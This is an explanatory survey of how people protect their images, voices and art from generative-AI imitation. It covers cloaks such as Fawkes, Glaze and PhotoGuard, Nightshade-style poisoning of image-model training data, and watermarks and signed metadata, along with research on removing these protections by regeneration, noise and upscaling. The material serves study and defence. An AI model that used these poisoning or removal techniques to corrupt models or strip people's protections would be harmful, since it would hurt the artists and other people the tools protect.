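# Protecting a person's images, voice and writing from AI misuse, compared with marking what AI models produce

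## Two points at which protection can be added

Many generative AI models can imitate a particular person in images, speech or text. A user can have a model draw in an artist's style from a few of her pictures, or use a few seconds of her recorded voice to generate speech she never gave. Researchers and companies have developed two technical strategies to limit this. Source protection is any change that people make to their own images, recordings or writing before release, to prevent misuse or to expose it afterwards. Output marking is any signal or record that a generating system attaches to what it produces, so that others can check where the content came from.

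In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective signals in visual content, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count five research communities that developed related techniques largely independently and measure success in incompatible ways. One group reports that a face-recognition service failed to identify someone, while another reports that a detector recovered a hidden message. To compare such results, it helps to know at what stage in a file's life each method acts.

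### One illustrator's work, from publication to circulation

An illustrator might post her drawings online, along with photographs of herself and short recordings in which she talks about her work. Until she publishes the files, she has full control of them and can alter them as she likes. Once they are online, a scraper (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) may collect them for a training set, or one person may save a dozen drawings and a voice clip. Whoever copied the files then trains a model on them or gives them to an already trained model to imitate. The model generates a drawing in her style, or a fake recording of her asking a client for money. People repost the result, platforms compress it, and a client wonders whether she made it.

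Source protection has to be added at publication because the owner controls the file only until release, as Zhang and colleagues note in following a single portrait along a similar path. It takes effect at one of two later points, depending on its kind. A cloak is a small change to an image or recording, meant to make a model misread it while people barely notice. It acts during training, cloning or generation, and should make the imitation come out wrong. A tracing mark is a signal in the source data that should show up in a model trained on it, or in that model's outputs. It does not stop the imitation, and is useful only if the illustrator suspects a model and looks for the signal.

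The company that runs the generator adds output marking when the content is generated. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content that a matching detector can find. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to the file. Both take effect when a client or platform checks the circulating file, after the model has already copied the person's style or voice.

### How a model comes to imitate her

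Many of the defences rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, a recording or a text, so that items the network treats as similar get similar lists. Two photographs of the illustrator's face have similar embeddings, even if the lighting differs. Many cloaks are designed to change the embedding a lot while barely changing the pixels.

The cloaks that target editing and style copying mostly have diffusion models in view. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, compares diffusion to a sugar cube dissolving in tea: the structure spreads out until none is left, and the model learns to run the process backwards. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, gives the arithmetic. Training software takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

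x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises, so x_t runs from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The software added the noise ε itself, so it can train the network to predict ε from x_t and t by comparing each prediction with the noise it added. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling then gives an estimate of the clean picture. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, moves to a slightly cleaner state and repeats, usually with a text prompt guiding each step. In latent diffusion, a common variant, all this happens on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. To edit an existing picture, such a system must first pass it through an encoder, which a cloak can target.

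A general model may imitate the illustrator's style poorly or not at all. The copier can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a few of her drawings, which adjusts its weights until it can reproduce her style on request. The copier can also skip training and give a finished model one of her pictures as a reference, or have an editing model alter a photograph of her. Zhang and colleagues distinguish training from direct use because the defender's goals differ. She wants to limit what a model can learn from her files as a whole during training, and to spoil what a finished model can produce from any single file.

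Cloning a voice takes very little audio. *CloneShield* (2025) divides the process into three steps: an encoder turns the reference recording into an embedding of the speaker, a second network combines that embedding with the new text, and a decoder produces the sound. *MiniMax-Speech* (MiniMax, 2025) describes a system in which the embedding is the same size however long the clip is, and which needs neither a transcript of the clip nor any training on the speaker. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports cloning from three seconds of audio, with models that anyone may download under an open licence.

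Cloned voices closely resemble the originals. MiniMax compared voice embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. On an English test set, pairs of genuine recordings of the same speaker averaged 0.730. Clones made from a transcribed sample averaged 0.738, so by this measure they resembled the sample as much as another real recording did. People still hear differences that the measure doesn't capture. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), three listeners heard a real clip from a meeting next to a clone saying the same words. They took the most convincing system's clone for the real clip in 35.6% of rounds, where guessing would give 50%. Posting a poor recording does not help the illustrator much. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports speaker similarity of about 76% from noisy reference clips and 74% from echoing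 ones, without a separate step to clean them.

### What each strategy asks of the people who use it

To cloak her work, the illustrator has to alter every file before posting it. She also has to guess at the copier's model, which she cannot inspect. Cloaking software therefore computes the change on a surrogate model that she can access, and the protection depends on transfer, the degree to which a cloak computed on one model also works on another. Zhang and colleagues observe that this reverses a habit of security research. Researchers who attack a model usually treat full access to it as the informative worst case, but a defender has no access to the copier's model, so the demanding test for her is one without access.

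The survey states the goal of a cloak as two conditions. The altered file x̃ must stay within a small distance of the original, so that it keeps its value for human viewers, and

F(g(x̃)) ≠ y

must hold, where F is the copier's system, y is the output the copier wants, and g is whatever happens to the file between release and use. Success is a failed imitation: a drawing that does not look like hers, or a voice that no one would take for hers.

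For marks, the second condition becomes V(g(x̃)) = 1, where V is a verifier that checks for the signal. The illustrator who uses a tracing mark needs to know less about the copier in advance, but the signal has to survive training, and she then has to be able to query the suspected model or collect its outputs. She succeeds if the imitation can be traced, and the evidence has to rule out innocent explanations, such as the model having been trained on duplicates of her drawings from elsewhere on the web, or on other people's pictures that happen to look like hers.

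With output marking, the generator's operator must mark each output, and the illustrator does not have to do anything. The operator knows its own generator, so it does not need a surrogate, but it must anticipate what people will do to the file later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses on its generated images, in which an encoder adds the watermark after generation and a matching decoder looks for it. If the marking succeeds, the client learns that the drawing came from a particular generator, but not whose style it copies or whether the illustrator agreed. Output marking cannot identify the drawing if the copier used a generator that adds no mark.

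A cloak and a watermark can look alike, since both are faint patterns in the pixels. *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes them by whether the pattern depends on the picture. A watermark carries a message that is independent of the picture, so it is useful only once somebody reads it with a decoder. A cloak is fitted to a particular picture and needs no decoder, because its purpose is to damage the copier's output.

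Signed metadata records how a file was made and edited without changing the picture itself. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works under C2PA, an open standard for such records. The digital signature becomes invalid if anyone tampers with the record. A valid signature identifies the signer but does not prove that the content is true.

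| Family | Who adds it, and when | What must work later | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak | The person, before publication | An unknown model misreads the file | The imitation fails |
| Tracing mark | The person or another owner of the data, before publication | The signal survives training, and the owner can test the model or its outputs | The owner can trace the imitation |
| Watermark | The operator of the generator, during or just after generation | The signal survives editing, and someone runs the matching detector | Others can recognise the output |
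| Signed metadata | The operator of the generator, when it creates the file | The record stays attached, and the viewer's software checks the signature | Others can recognise the output and read its history |

The last two rows describe these tools as output marking, but Young and colleagues also recommend signed records for authentic work. The illustrator could sign her own drawings to show which ones are hers. An opponent can try to defeat either a cloak or a mark, but can also try to forge any kind of mark by placing a valid-looking one on content that the named source did not make. For example, a forger might put a generator's watermark on one of the illustrator's genuine drawings so that her client thinks AI made it.

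### Ordinary processing and deliberate removal

Platforms compress and resize uploads, people crop pictures, and messaging apps re-encode sound. This ordinary processing isn't intended to affect any protection in the file, whereas deliberate removal is meant to get rid of it. According to Gowal and colleagues, watermark detection has to work on average over a range of likely changes to handle ordinary processing, but against an attacker it has to work after the worst change the attacker can find. They describe training for that worst case as largely unsolved.

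In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) tested four cloaks and four watermarks against the same everyday edits. All four watermarks kept more than 99% of their message bits after compression and blurring, but cropping and resizing brought two of them down to 50% and 54%, about what random guessing would achieve. A claim that a method "survives editing" therefore means little unless it lists the edits. Signed metadata fares worse because it often disappears by accident, according to Gowal and colleagues.

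Purification means processing a protected or marked file to remove the hidden change while keeping the content. Its most important form is regeneration, in which a generative model re-creates the content. With a diffusion model, the attacker adds enough noise to obscure the hidden change, then has the model remove the noise. Because the model learned from clean pictures, it restores the lines and colours of the drawing but tends not to restore a faint pattern that those pictures lack. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) adds that compression into a latent may also discard the pattern, because it keeps mainly what matters to perception. More noise destroys more of the protection, but it can also alter things the attacker wants to keep, such as the identity of a face.

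An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, an attacker who can run the illustrator's cloaking software could make pairs of protected and unprotected pictures and train a model to remove the protection. Removal does not have to be adaptive, so a copier may need less skill than this. The method that Pleimling and colleagues tested weakened a wide range of protections without inside knowledge of any of them. They also stress that the defender gets only one chance. Once the illustrator's drawing is online, she cannot strengthen the copies that others hold, and a copier can try again whenever a better method appears.

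Zhang and colleagues grade each protection by the hardest kind of test researchers have run on it. From easiest to hardest, researchers can test the unchanged file against a fixed system, put the file through routine processing, or try to remove the protection using knowledge of how it works. The grade is "adaptive" if researchers have run the third kind of test, whether or not the protection held.

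### Measuring whether a method works

A detector's true positive rate is the share of marked items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked items it wrongly flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so an operator can always raise the true positive rate by lowering the threshold, but this also raises the false positive rate. Either rate alone can be very misleading. When Baroudi and colleagues ran a publicly available detector of synthetic speech on air-traffic radio, it flagged 95% of one system's clones but also 99% of the genuine recordings.

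Low false positive rates matter most where marked items are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 10,000 carry a watermark, with a detector that catches 99% of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 9,900 marked images and 9,900 unmarked ones, so half of the flagged images are unmarked. At 0.1%, the rate at which Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks, the number of unmarked images flagged drops to 990.

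Cloaks have no detector, so evaluators have to judge the imitation itself. Low resemblance between the illustrator's photograph and an edited version is weak evidence that the cloak worked, because editing changes a picture anyway. Tang and Bharati therefore apply the same edits to unprotected pictures and credit the cloak only with the additional loss of resemblance.

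## How image cloaks interfere with face recognition, editing and style copying

Most image cloaks use the same kind of search to find small pixel changes that move a picture's embedding far from where it started. They differ in which network computes the embedding, where they try to move it, and what the copier does with the file.

### Searching for the change

The illustrator's software starts with a surrogate model, such as a face-recognition network that anyone can download. It then picks a target, for example a photograph of someone who looks nothing like her. The rest is a search for the change δ that solves

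minimise D(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x_T)), subject to |δ| ≤ ρ

Here x is her photograph as a list of pixel values, δ is the list of amounts to add to those values, and x_T is the target picture. Φ is the part of the surrogate that turns a picture into an embedding, and D is the distance between two embeddings. |δ| measures how visible the change is, and ρ is the limit on |δ|.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) used this targeted form in *Fawkes*, an early cloak against face recognition. Ideally, they wanted to push the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, in any direction. But aiming at a target made the search faster and avoided extreme embeddings that would have stood out to anyone checking the data.

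The software starts with no change to the picture, or a very small one, and measures how far the picture's embedding is from the target's. It then works backwards through the network to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would shorten that distance. These directions are called the gradient. The software moves each value a small step in the helpful direction, keeps the total change within the limit, and repeats. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, used 200 steps for PhotoGuard, their cloak against AI editing, and let each value change by at most 16/255 of the full brightness range. Fawkes instead limits DSSIM, a score meant to reflect how much distortion people perceive.

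### Why invisible changes add up

A 512 by 512 colour picture has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values. Suppose that each runs from 0 to 1, and that one number in the embedding is simply a weighted sum of them, with an average absolute weight of 0.001. A change of 8/255, or about 0.031, is hard to see and contributes only about 0.00003 to the sum. But if the software gives every change the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up:

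786,432 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 24.7

Random noise of the same strength has much less effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift from random signs is √786,432 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.028, which is nearly 900 times smaller. The illustrator therefore cannot protect a photograph by adding a little grain. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, so the software has to recompute the directions after every step.

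### Face recognition: Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes is designed for cases where someone collects a person's photographs and trains a recognition model on them. Training on cloaked photographs makes the model associate her name with the wrong region of the embedding space. When the model later processes an uncloaked photograph of her, such as one from a street camera, the photograph's embedding lies far from that region, so the model identifies her as someone else whose region is closer. This works only if the model is trained to recognize enough other people. In one of Shan and colleagues' tests, protection rose from 68% when the model could recognize two people to over 99% when it could recognize more than six.

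The researchers trained four face recognition networks, using two datasets and two designs. When the user and the tracker shared a network, the cloaks worked every time. When the networks differed, the cloaks moved the embedding only slightly in the tracker's network. The researchers then trained the users' networks to resist small disturbances, reasoning that a change strong enough to fool a robust network would fool others too. Cloaks computed on these robust networks protected at least 95% of test photographs in every pairing.

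To test the cloaks on commercial services, the team uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one of its own members, then tried to identify that person in 32 uncloaked ones. Ordinary cloaks prevented recognition in 100% of cases on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++, a Chinese service. Cloaks from a robust surrogate reached 100% on all three. But in a separate test, protection fell below 39% once uncloaked photographs made up more than 15% of the person's training photographs.

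Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that large recognition systems don't usually train on each individual. They compute the embedding of a new photograph and look for the closest matches in a gallery of labelled ones. LowKey therefore has no target, and pushes the gallery photograph's embedding away from the original in several surrogates at once. It maximises

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

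where x′ is the cloaked photograph, fᵢ is the i-th of n surrogates, A finds and crops the face, and G blurs the picture. LPIPS estimates the visible difference, and α sets how much that difference counts. Including a blurred copy favours smoother changes, which are more likely to survive filtering.

The researchers cloaked the gallery photographs of 100 of the 530 people in a dataset, then tried to identify those people from other photographs. They ran Fawkes at its highest setting for comparison. The table gives the share of photographs that each service still recognised.

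| Gallery photographs | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, 50 closest matches | Microsoft, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The Fawkes results are far worse than the 100% protection its developers reported. LowKey's developers had an interest in the comparison, but their result is the better guide to how Fawkes would have served most users because they tested 100 people, while the commercial test of Fawkes covered one person and 50 uploaded photographs. Both tests used the services as they were in 2020 and 2021.

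### Editing: PhotoGuard

The simpler version of PhotoGuard targets the encoder that compresses a photograph before a latent diffusion model edits it:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², with no value of δ larger than 16/255

E is the encoder, and z_target is the compressed form of some useless picture, such as a plain grey one. The editor then works from something close to grey, but it still follows the user's text. In an example from Salman and colleagues, a user wants to turn a photograph of two men into a wedding picture. With the encoder cloak, the result still showed two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws.

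The full-diffusion version aims at the finished edit instead:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖²

Here f is the whole editing process, including the user's text, and x_target is the picture it should produce. In the wedding example, the suits disappeared. This version takes much more computation because the software has to trace the effect of each pixel back through repeated denoising. Tracing the whole process needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor has, so the researchers traced only a few steps.

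The researchers tested both versions on 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, and compared edits of cloaked pictures with edits of the originals. On a similarity score (SSIM) that equals 1 for identical pictures, random noise gave 0.75, the encoder version 0.58 and the full-diffusion version 0.50. The noise result fits the arithmetic above. The cloaks changed the edits, but the scores do not measure what share of edits became unusable. The researchers computed the cloaks on the same model they tested, so the experiment could not measure whether the cloaks work against other models.

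### Style copying and personalised models: Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Shan, Cryan and colleagues developed Glaze with professional artists (*Glaze*, 2023). It is designed to make a model fine-tuned on the illustrator's drawings learn a style other than hers. Glaze uses a style-transfer model to repaint her drawing in another style and takes the result as the target, x_T, because an unrelated painting would differ from the drawing in subject as well as style. According to Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, the repainting keeps most of the colours and composition. Glaze selects a style that is moderately different from hers, because a close one would protect little and a distant one would require visible changes.

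Shan and colleagues argued that only artists could judge whether an imitation had succeeded, and surveyed 1,156 members of the artist community. About 93% of the artists rated the protection as successful, and 92% found the changes small enough not to spoil the art. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of her online work, 87.2% still rated the protection as successful. Uncloaked work thus seemed to weaken Glaze much less than it weakened Fawkes, although artists' ratings are not directly comparable with a recogniser's errors. The success rate stayed above 85% against the countermeasures the team tried. The researchers first assumed that artist and copier use the same network to extract features, which they thought reasonable because most copiers then used Stable Diffusion. They later relaxed this assumption.

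Mist combines PhotoGuard's two approaches. *DCT-Shield* (2025) describes it as a weighted mixture of an attack on the encoder and an attack on the denoising process, with a chosen target picture. The encoder attack pulls the compressed artwork towards the target, while the denoising attack interferes with the noise predictions from which a model learns. Mist was meant for art, but people have also used it to protect images against editing. Martin and colleagues note that it leaves more visible traces than Glaze and that artists have evaluated it less.

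Anti-DreamBooth is designed to protect people from DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches an image model to depict a particular person from a handful of photographs. The model's weights adapt to cloaked photographs during fine-tuning, so a cloak computed on the model before fine-tuning may stop working. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates between training a surrogate model on the photographs and adjusting the cloak to increase that model's errors in predicting noise. The aim is to produce photographs that a model still learns badly from, even after adapting to them.

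### Corrupting a concept: Nightshade

Nightshade is meant to damage the copier's model more widely. Someone who wants to corrupt the concept "dog" alters pictures of dogs so that their embeddings move towards those of another concept, such as cats. People still see a dog, and the caption still contains the word. A model trained on enough of these images and captions learns to associate "dog" with the features of a cat. It may then draw the wrong animal for anyone who requests a dog, including users who aren't trying to copy the artist.

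Altered pictures can corrupt what a model learns even from a training set of billions, because the effect depends on how many pictures show a given concept, and for many concepts this number is small. According to Martin and colleagues, tens of altered pictures can noticeably bias what a model learns about a concept, and the damage tends to spread to related words, such as "puppy" and "wolf". Nightshade can deter scraping by making it riskier for developers, but it doesn't specifically stop anyone from imitating the illustrator's style.

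### Why transfer is so difficult

All of these tools tailor their pixel changes to a surrogate network. In the example above, the shift of 24.7 required every change to have the right sign. A different network has different weights, so some of the signs will be wrong for it. If all the weights have the same size and a share p of the changes still have the right sign, the shift is (2p − 1) × 24.7. At 55% agreement the shift drops to about 2.5, and at 50% it is zero. The defender cannot make up for this with much larger changes, because people would see them.

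The illustrator could in principle find the right directions for a commercial editor by trial and error. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) estimate in *MIRAGE* that this would take thousands of queries per picture, at 15 to 30 seconds each, and cost more than $50 in total. Even then, the copier could switch to another editor.

Computing a cloak on several surrogate networks can make it much more effective against other networks. When Cherepanova and colleagues used a single face network, that network placed the right person among its 50 closest matches only 0.4% of the time, but other networks did so up to 53.0% of the time. With four surrogates combined, the rate was between 2.4% and 4.2% on four networks outside the combination. Those networks were closely related to the surrogates and trained on the same data, so LowKey's results on Amazon and Microsoft are stronger evidence of transfer.

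Cloaks against editing have transferred much less well. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) notes that these cloaks often lose their effect on unfamiliar or differently built models. In June 2026, Nasery and colleagues used a current open editor to compute both versions of PhotoGuard and two later cloaks, then tested them on 148 pictures submitted to commercial editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. PhotoGuard spoiled between 2.0% and 12.8% of the edits, depending on the version and the editor. The best result for either later cloak was 14.2%, although its developers had designed it to transfer. These figures may overstate the cloaks' effect because they include any edits that would have failed without a cloak.

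Face recognisers all learn to tell people apart, so a change that disrupts one has a fair chance of disrupting another. Editors vary more in how they process a picture. *DiE-VL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent open editors that process the picture in two ways. An encoder compresses it, as in the models that PhotoGuard targeted. A vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, also reads it alongside the user's instruction and steers the generation. A cloak aimed at the encoder or the denoising process may have little effect on the vision-language model. Editors also resize pictures differently and give their vision-language models different background instructions, so the same cloaked picture can affect them differently. Newer cloaks target the vision-language model or the safety filters of commercial editors.

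In 2023, Salman and colleagues warned that PhotoGuard might not work on future models and that no cloak would transfer perfectly. They proposed that developers train new models so that old cloaks still work on them.

### The structure of Glaze and Nightshade changes

A cloak that people barely notice can still have a regular pattern. In December 2025, Martin and colleagues looked for such patterns in nine artworks. They made four versions of each: one unprotected, one with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They ran all 36 files through a detector trained to reconstruct the hidden change, and analysed 42 further pictures without it.

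In the detector's embeddings, the four versions of an artwork stayed close together, with smaller groupings by protection method. The researchers concluded that the tools change the picture in structured ways without altering its overall meaning. Because the embeddings came from a detector, they do not measure how far Glaze shifts a drawing's style in the image generator it is meant to mislead.

The frequency analysis, which did not depend on the detector, separates a picture's broad gradations from its fine detail and shows the directions in which they run. Both tools concentrated their changes along directions already prominent in the artwork, such as those of its edges and shading, whereas random noise would spread across all directions. Glaze raised the energy fairly smoothly across coarse and fine detail. Nightshade added more to the broadest gradations and had a sharper peak in the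 finest detail. The changes are hard to see partly because they follow the drawing's own structure, but a detector can be trained to recognise this regularity.

In another test, Martin and colleagues blacked out one patch of the unprotected picture at a time and measured how much the result differed from the protected version. They took the maps of these differences as evidence that the cloak's changes follow the shapes in the picture. This is weaker evidence, because blacking out a bright patch produces a large difference whether or not the cloak is strong there. On a smoothly shaded cube, the maps for Glaze, Nightshade and the two combined were nearly identical.

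The team also laid noise from each tool over a clean picture, using masks of various shapes and strengths. The detector flagged 50.0% of the overlays with Glaze noise, 93.8% of those with Nightshade noise and 100% of those with noise from both. These are not detection rates for artworks protected in the normal way. The detector had also learned specifically from Glaze and Nightshade changes, and it never flagged the coarsest random noise. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, a later version of the study by Martin, Chan and Ma, limits its conclusions to detectors that work by reconstruction. The result is still a warning for artists who think of applying both tools to be safe, because the combination was easier to detect than either tool alone, and a detector that can reconstruct a change can also try to subtract it.

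## How image cloaks are removed, and attempts to make them last

The illustrator chooses a cloak once, when she publishes a photograph, but anyone who copies the photograph can choose a model at any later time. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this timing defeats every cloak against face recognition, however well it works when released.

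### The argument from a single move

The researchers describe a game played in rounds. In each round, people publish newly cloaked photographs, and a company that scrapes the web adds them to its collection. Suppose that by round five the company has found a training method that resists the cloaks from rounds one to four. It can train on those photographs and ignore newer ones until it can handle their cloaks too. A better cloak in round six does not protect someone whose earlier photographs are already in the collection, because a model trained on pictures of a person at 20 can still recognise that person at 30. To protect someone, a cloak therefore has to defeat every model that anyone builds for as long as their face stays recognisable.

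The company can get such a model by waiting for face recognition to improve, or by running the public cloaking tool on other people's photographs and training a model to resist the cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried both approaches on a dataset of more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they cloaked all of that person's photographs in the dataset, then tried to identify the person from uncloaked photographs.

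An ordinary recogniser misidentified people who had cloaked their photographs with Fawkes or LowKey in 55% to 77% of cases, compared with 8% for unprotected people. The researchers then ran both tools on photographs from half of the people in the dataset, and fine-tuned the recogniser to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions of a face similar embeddings. After that, it recognised people who cloaked their photographs as reliably as everyone else.

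They also trained a detector on photographs of 25 people and tested it on photographs of 20 others. It caught 99.8% of the cloaked photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were cloaked. A company could use such a detector to discard cloaked photographs. The researchers add that the police could use it to single out people who try to hide.

To test whether someone could defeat the cloaks by waiting for better recognisers, the researchers ran Fawkes and LowKey against recognisers that neither tool had been built to defeat. Fawkes 1.0, an April 2021 update, caused errors in 100% of cases on its own surrogate, the model used to design the cloak. It failed against MagFace, released in March 2021, and against a recogniser the team built from CLIP, a general model of images and text that OpenAI released in January 2021. LowKey still worked against MagFace but largely failed against the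 CLIP-based recogniser. Upgrading the cloak did not help people who had used the old one. When half of a person's photographs carried the original Fawkes cloak and half the new one, the new cloak's own surrogate made errors in only 6% of cases.

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that waiting for newer models defeats cloaks. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so the cloaks failed to transfer to models that already existed. LowKey still had some effect on the CLIP-based recogniser, raising its error rate from about 8% to 16%.

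A side experiment with ordinary object recognition tests the effect of time more directly. The researchers used four networks from 2015 to compute altered pictures. Another network from December 2015 classified only 8% of these pictures correctly, while one from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, although nobody had designed it to resist the changes. Progress was uneven, though, and the changes still lowered the 2020 network's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

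### What the argument assumes

Someone must have kept the old copies and must know who is in them. This is a safe assumption for companies that scrape continuously, but a person who decides next year to imitate the illustrator may find only her newer files, unless a web archive has kept the older ones.

The argument also depends on the protected thing staying the same. A face changes slowly, but an artist's style may change faster. A copier who wants her recent style needs recent drawings, which may carry a newer cloak. He can wait for a way to remove that one too, but by then her style may have changed again. Delay protects her more against a forger who wants to undercut her on a commission this month, and can't wait for better models, than against a face-recognition company that can identify her just as well in five years.

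Training a model to resist a cloak depends on access to the cloaking tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concede that a cloak with secret randomness for each user might prevent a company from training a resistant model on cloaked images it makes itself. They say how to design such a cloak is an open problem, and it would not stop a company from waiting for a newer model that the cloak doesn't fool. They also point out that a person who alters her appearance in front of the camera has the advantage instead, because the recogniser is already in place and she can adapt to it.

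The experiments favoured the company by using curated photographs and cloaking only one person at a time. They also favoured the user in several ways. The photographs were already cropped to a fixed size, so the cloak did not have to survive unknown preprocessing, and only the closest match counted, although the police could look through a list of 50. The researchers also let the user cloak every photograph, whereas most people already have uncloaked photographs online, and one of these was enough to break the protection. A company could also train on pictures that predate the first cloaking tools. For faces, this problem is more immediate than future advances in computer vision, and it would remain even with a perfect cloak, so the researchers looked to legislation.

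### Ordinary image tools against style cloaks

Artists are better placed than people with years of snapshots online, because they can cloak each new work before anyone sees it. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested whether this is enough. They favoured the cloaks by assuming that the copier had access only to protected pictures.

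The team took 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and protected them with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, with and without countermeasures, and used it to generate images of ten subjects in each artist's style. All four countermeasures drew on existing techniques. One added random noise, and another regenerated the picture with a diffusion model. The most effective added noise and then ran the picture through an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. The upscaler was trained on noisy pictures, so it removed the cloak along with the added noise. The fourth method was more complex and needed full access to the model, but brought no clear advantage.

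Paid raters saw two imitations side by side, one made from protected art and one from unprotected art, next to samples of the artist's real work. They chose which had higher quality and, separately, which was closer to the artist's style. Five raters judged each pair, and the researchers excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of the control questions wrong. The imitation from protected art should win 50% of the votes if the cloak had no effect, and almost none if it worked perfectly. The table gives that imitation's share of the votes, with quality first and style second.

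| Cloak | No countermeasure | Noise and upscaling | Best of four countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% / 21.8% | 45.0% / 44.0% | 56.6% / 52.4% |
| Glaze | 22.2% / 30.8% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 56.6% / 51.2% |
| Mist | 9.0% / 19.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |

Hönig and colleagues conclude that anyone can easily bypass all three cloaks. The middle column supports this well, although the imitations remained slightly worse than those from unprotected art. The last column is harder to interpret because, for each subject, it compares the imitation that raters liked best out of four with a single imitation from unprotected art. If all five pictures came from equally good methods and raters could rank them perfectly, the best of the four would win 80% of the time. A result just above 50% therefore does not show that the cloak had lost all effect, but it does show what a copier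 can achieve by trying four methods and keeping the best picture.

Glaze gave weak protection even before anyone tried to remove it. The researchers estimate that the original evaluation implied a vote share of at most 10% on their scale. They attribute the difference from their own result to the fine-tuning software, which an artist cannot choose for a copier. They used a standard public script, while the Glaze developers had used their own, which ran an older version of Stable Diffusion than their paper reported and produced worse imitations even from unprotected art.

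The averages also hide large differences between artists. After noise and upscaling, imitations of Glaze-protected work won 12% of the quality votes for one contemporary artist and 56% for Edward Hopper. The cloaks tended to work best for artists whom the model imitated badly even without them. An artist cannot tell from the tool whether she is one of them.

The raters were not artists. Most of the artists the team approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Untrained raters may miss differences that the illustrator would notice, but many of her potential clients may miss them too.

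### The Glaze team's replies

The Glaze team had already criticized an earlier removal method in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). Their main objections were that the method did little for artists not famous enough to be in the model's training data, that its evaluation used poor measures, and that it damaged imitations made from clean pictures. Hönig and colleagues designed their study with these objections in mind. They used human raters and found that noise and upscaling worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

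In an undated reply to that study, the Glaze team confirmed that noise and upscaling significantly affected the first version of the tool and somewhat affected version 2.0. But it argued that the method damages the art as it removes the cloak, because the upscaler replaces many of the original pixels with guesses. The team said smooth, flat-coloured work survives this fairly well, while faces, textured art and high-contrast art suffer. It first tested its own version of the attack, and later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures.

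Hönig and colleagues had checked for this kind of damage by asking raters to compare original artworks with copies that had gone through noise and upscaling. Raters preferred the processed copy for quality in 50% of comparisons and for style in 48.3%. This is evidence against the method generally ruining the art. But the check covered only two works by each of six artists, so heavy damage to a few textured pieces might not show in the averages.

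Hönig and colleagues tried Glaze 2.0 on one artist's cartoon-like drawings and still obtained nearly perfect imitations, even though the cloak had become more visible. The Glaze team then released version 2.1 to resist the attack. Hönig and colleagues accept that 2.1 specifically targets their methods, but point out that it cannot help art already published with earlier versions.

The two sides disagree most about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It argues that artists suffer harm every day, and that they can update the tool and protect their pictures again when a new attack appears. The comparison only partly works, because a Glaze update doesn't protect copies of a drawing that other people have already saved, whereas an antivirus update protects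 the computer it runs on. The update does help against copiers who arrive later and find only the new version. The Glaze website describes the tool as not a permanent solution, citing Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, and presents it as help for artists until the law catches up.

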